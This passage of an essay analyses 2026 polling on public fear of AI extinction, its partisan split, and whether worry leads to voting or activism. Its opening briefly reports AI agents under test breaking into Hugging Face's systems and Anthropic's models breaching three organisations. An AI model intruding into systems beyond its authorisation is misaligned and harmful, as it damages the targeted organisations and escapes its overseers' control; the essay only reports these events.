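The events of that summer may explain the rise. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. In September, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported, current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive,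 called for a slowdown. Politico's pollsters questioned 2,064 Americans while this was in the news. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also appeared after a week of warnings.

But YouGov's two American readings are three years apart, so they can't show whether liberals became more worried that summer or long before it. Polls that worded the question differently can't show this either. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, and in September 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The second statement is easier to agree with, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

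Other things had also changed people's feelings about AI. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that the share of American workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27 percent. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center near them, and 48 percent of Americans strongly opposed it. Gallup published the data center findings in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. People who already resent AI because of their jobs or electricity bills may be more willing to say that it could end humanity.

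The breaches and warnings may have frightened liberals that summer, but conservatives' concern didn't rise. Trust may be part of the reason. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes tests in which people read that they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. People may also have followed their own side's politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea.

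The political divide also depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But in Politico's poll, 17 percent on each side said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In March, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52 percent of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Very conservative voters were the most concerned, at 63 percent. Conservatives may fear losing control to machines as much as liberals do, but doubt that it would end in extinction.

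Pollsters could learn more about cause and effect if a breach became public unexpectedly during a survey. People interviewed the day before and the day after should differ little except in having heard the news, so the news would probably be the cause of a sudden jump in concern. An experiment like the one in Zurich isolates the effect even better, but only for a few headlines, not for months of coverage and conversation.

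### Votes, petitions and chatbots

The midterm elections of November 2026 should have been a good time to see whether worry about AI affects how people vote. Yet a few days beforehand, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing a poll for The Argument, feared that only a crisis would make AI more salient.

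A voter who ranks healthcare above AI can still be sincerely worried about AI. She may be unable to pay for her medicine, and she can base her vote on AI only if the candidates disagree about it.

Many more people support regulation than rank AI as a priority. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. But this support is weak evidence of worry about a catastrophe, because at least 13 percent must have wanted the standards without being concerned about human survival. Engagious likewise found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

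Perceived risk does seem to matter for support in other cases. In *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of coronavirus and climate change, people who saw more threat were more willing to support government spending on research to reduce it. This was true even among people with similar politics and similar views of how effective such measures would be. But stating support in a survey takes little effort, and the government's money is only indirectly the respondents' own.

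Signing a petition takes a little more effort than stating a worry. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants the chance to sign one for responsible AI development, but in their article they concentrate on the ratings and don't say whether the headlines about catastrophe led more people to sign. Trippenbach and colleagues measured interest partly through internet searches, and accepted that records of donations and memberships would be better evidence.

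Liberals, whose concern about extinction has grown, use AI less often than conservatives. In a March survey by YouGov (2026), 18 percent of very liberal Americans said they used it regularly, compared with 28 percent of very conservative ones, although more of the very liberal had tried it. These figures compare groups, so they don't show that the liberals who worry about extinction are the ones avoiding AI. Some may avoid it because they are concerned about artists' livelihoods or the electricity it consumes.

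Heavy users of AI can also be worried about it and politically active. Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they called "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI avidly, worry acutely about it (mostly because of their jobs) and join protests much more often than the average citizen. The researchers picked out this group partly for its combination of concern and activism, so the group isn't evidence that concern leads to activism.

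### Disbelief or lack of means

People who feel helpless may do nothing about a danger they fully believe in. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Sanders told a forum in Washington in September 2026 that the public has had "virtually no input" into the development of AI.

*Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson, 2026) is based on interviews with 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. The researchers asked them to imagine a massive cyberattack that disrupted daily life, and expected some to deny the risk. Participants often said instead that they felt powerless and that nobody could stop the rise of AI. The researchers call this resigned acceptance and see it as part of the same problem as denial, but people can believe a danger exists and still think they can't prevent it. The sample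 was small and chosen for convenience, so the study can't show how common either attitude is.

Opposition to data centers suggests that people may be more willing to act when they can influence the result. A resident can object to a planned data center at a council meeting, and the council may reject it. But these objections have little to do with extinction. The Associated Press poll that Common Dreams describes found widespread concern about data centers' effect on local water supplies and electricity prices.

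Having little influence over AI is a weaker excuse for ignoring its risks if a person cares about everybody, not just themselves. Suppose Mara has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and one candidate would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If ten minutes of reading led her to vote for that candidate instead of the other, her own chance of survival would rise by only 1 in 10 billion, which is hardly worth her time. But the same improvement for eight billion people would save 0.8 lives on average, and most people would spend ten minutes to save a stranger's life. Her lack of influence is a better excuse if she couldn't tell from her reading which candidate would make AI safer, since she might then vote for the wrong one.

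Researchers could separate disbelief from helplessness by offering people something effective to do. For example, before a close legislative vote on an AI safety bill, they could ask worried voters to send their representative a prewritten letter. If many send it, the lack of an effective way to act probably explains much of their earlier inaction. If hardly any do, they may not believe what they told the pollster, or they may just dislike sending letters. Asking a similar group to send a letter about healthcare, which voters say they care about, would help show which.
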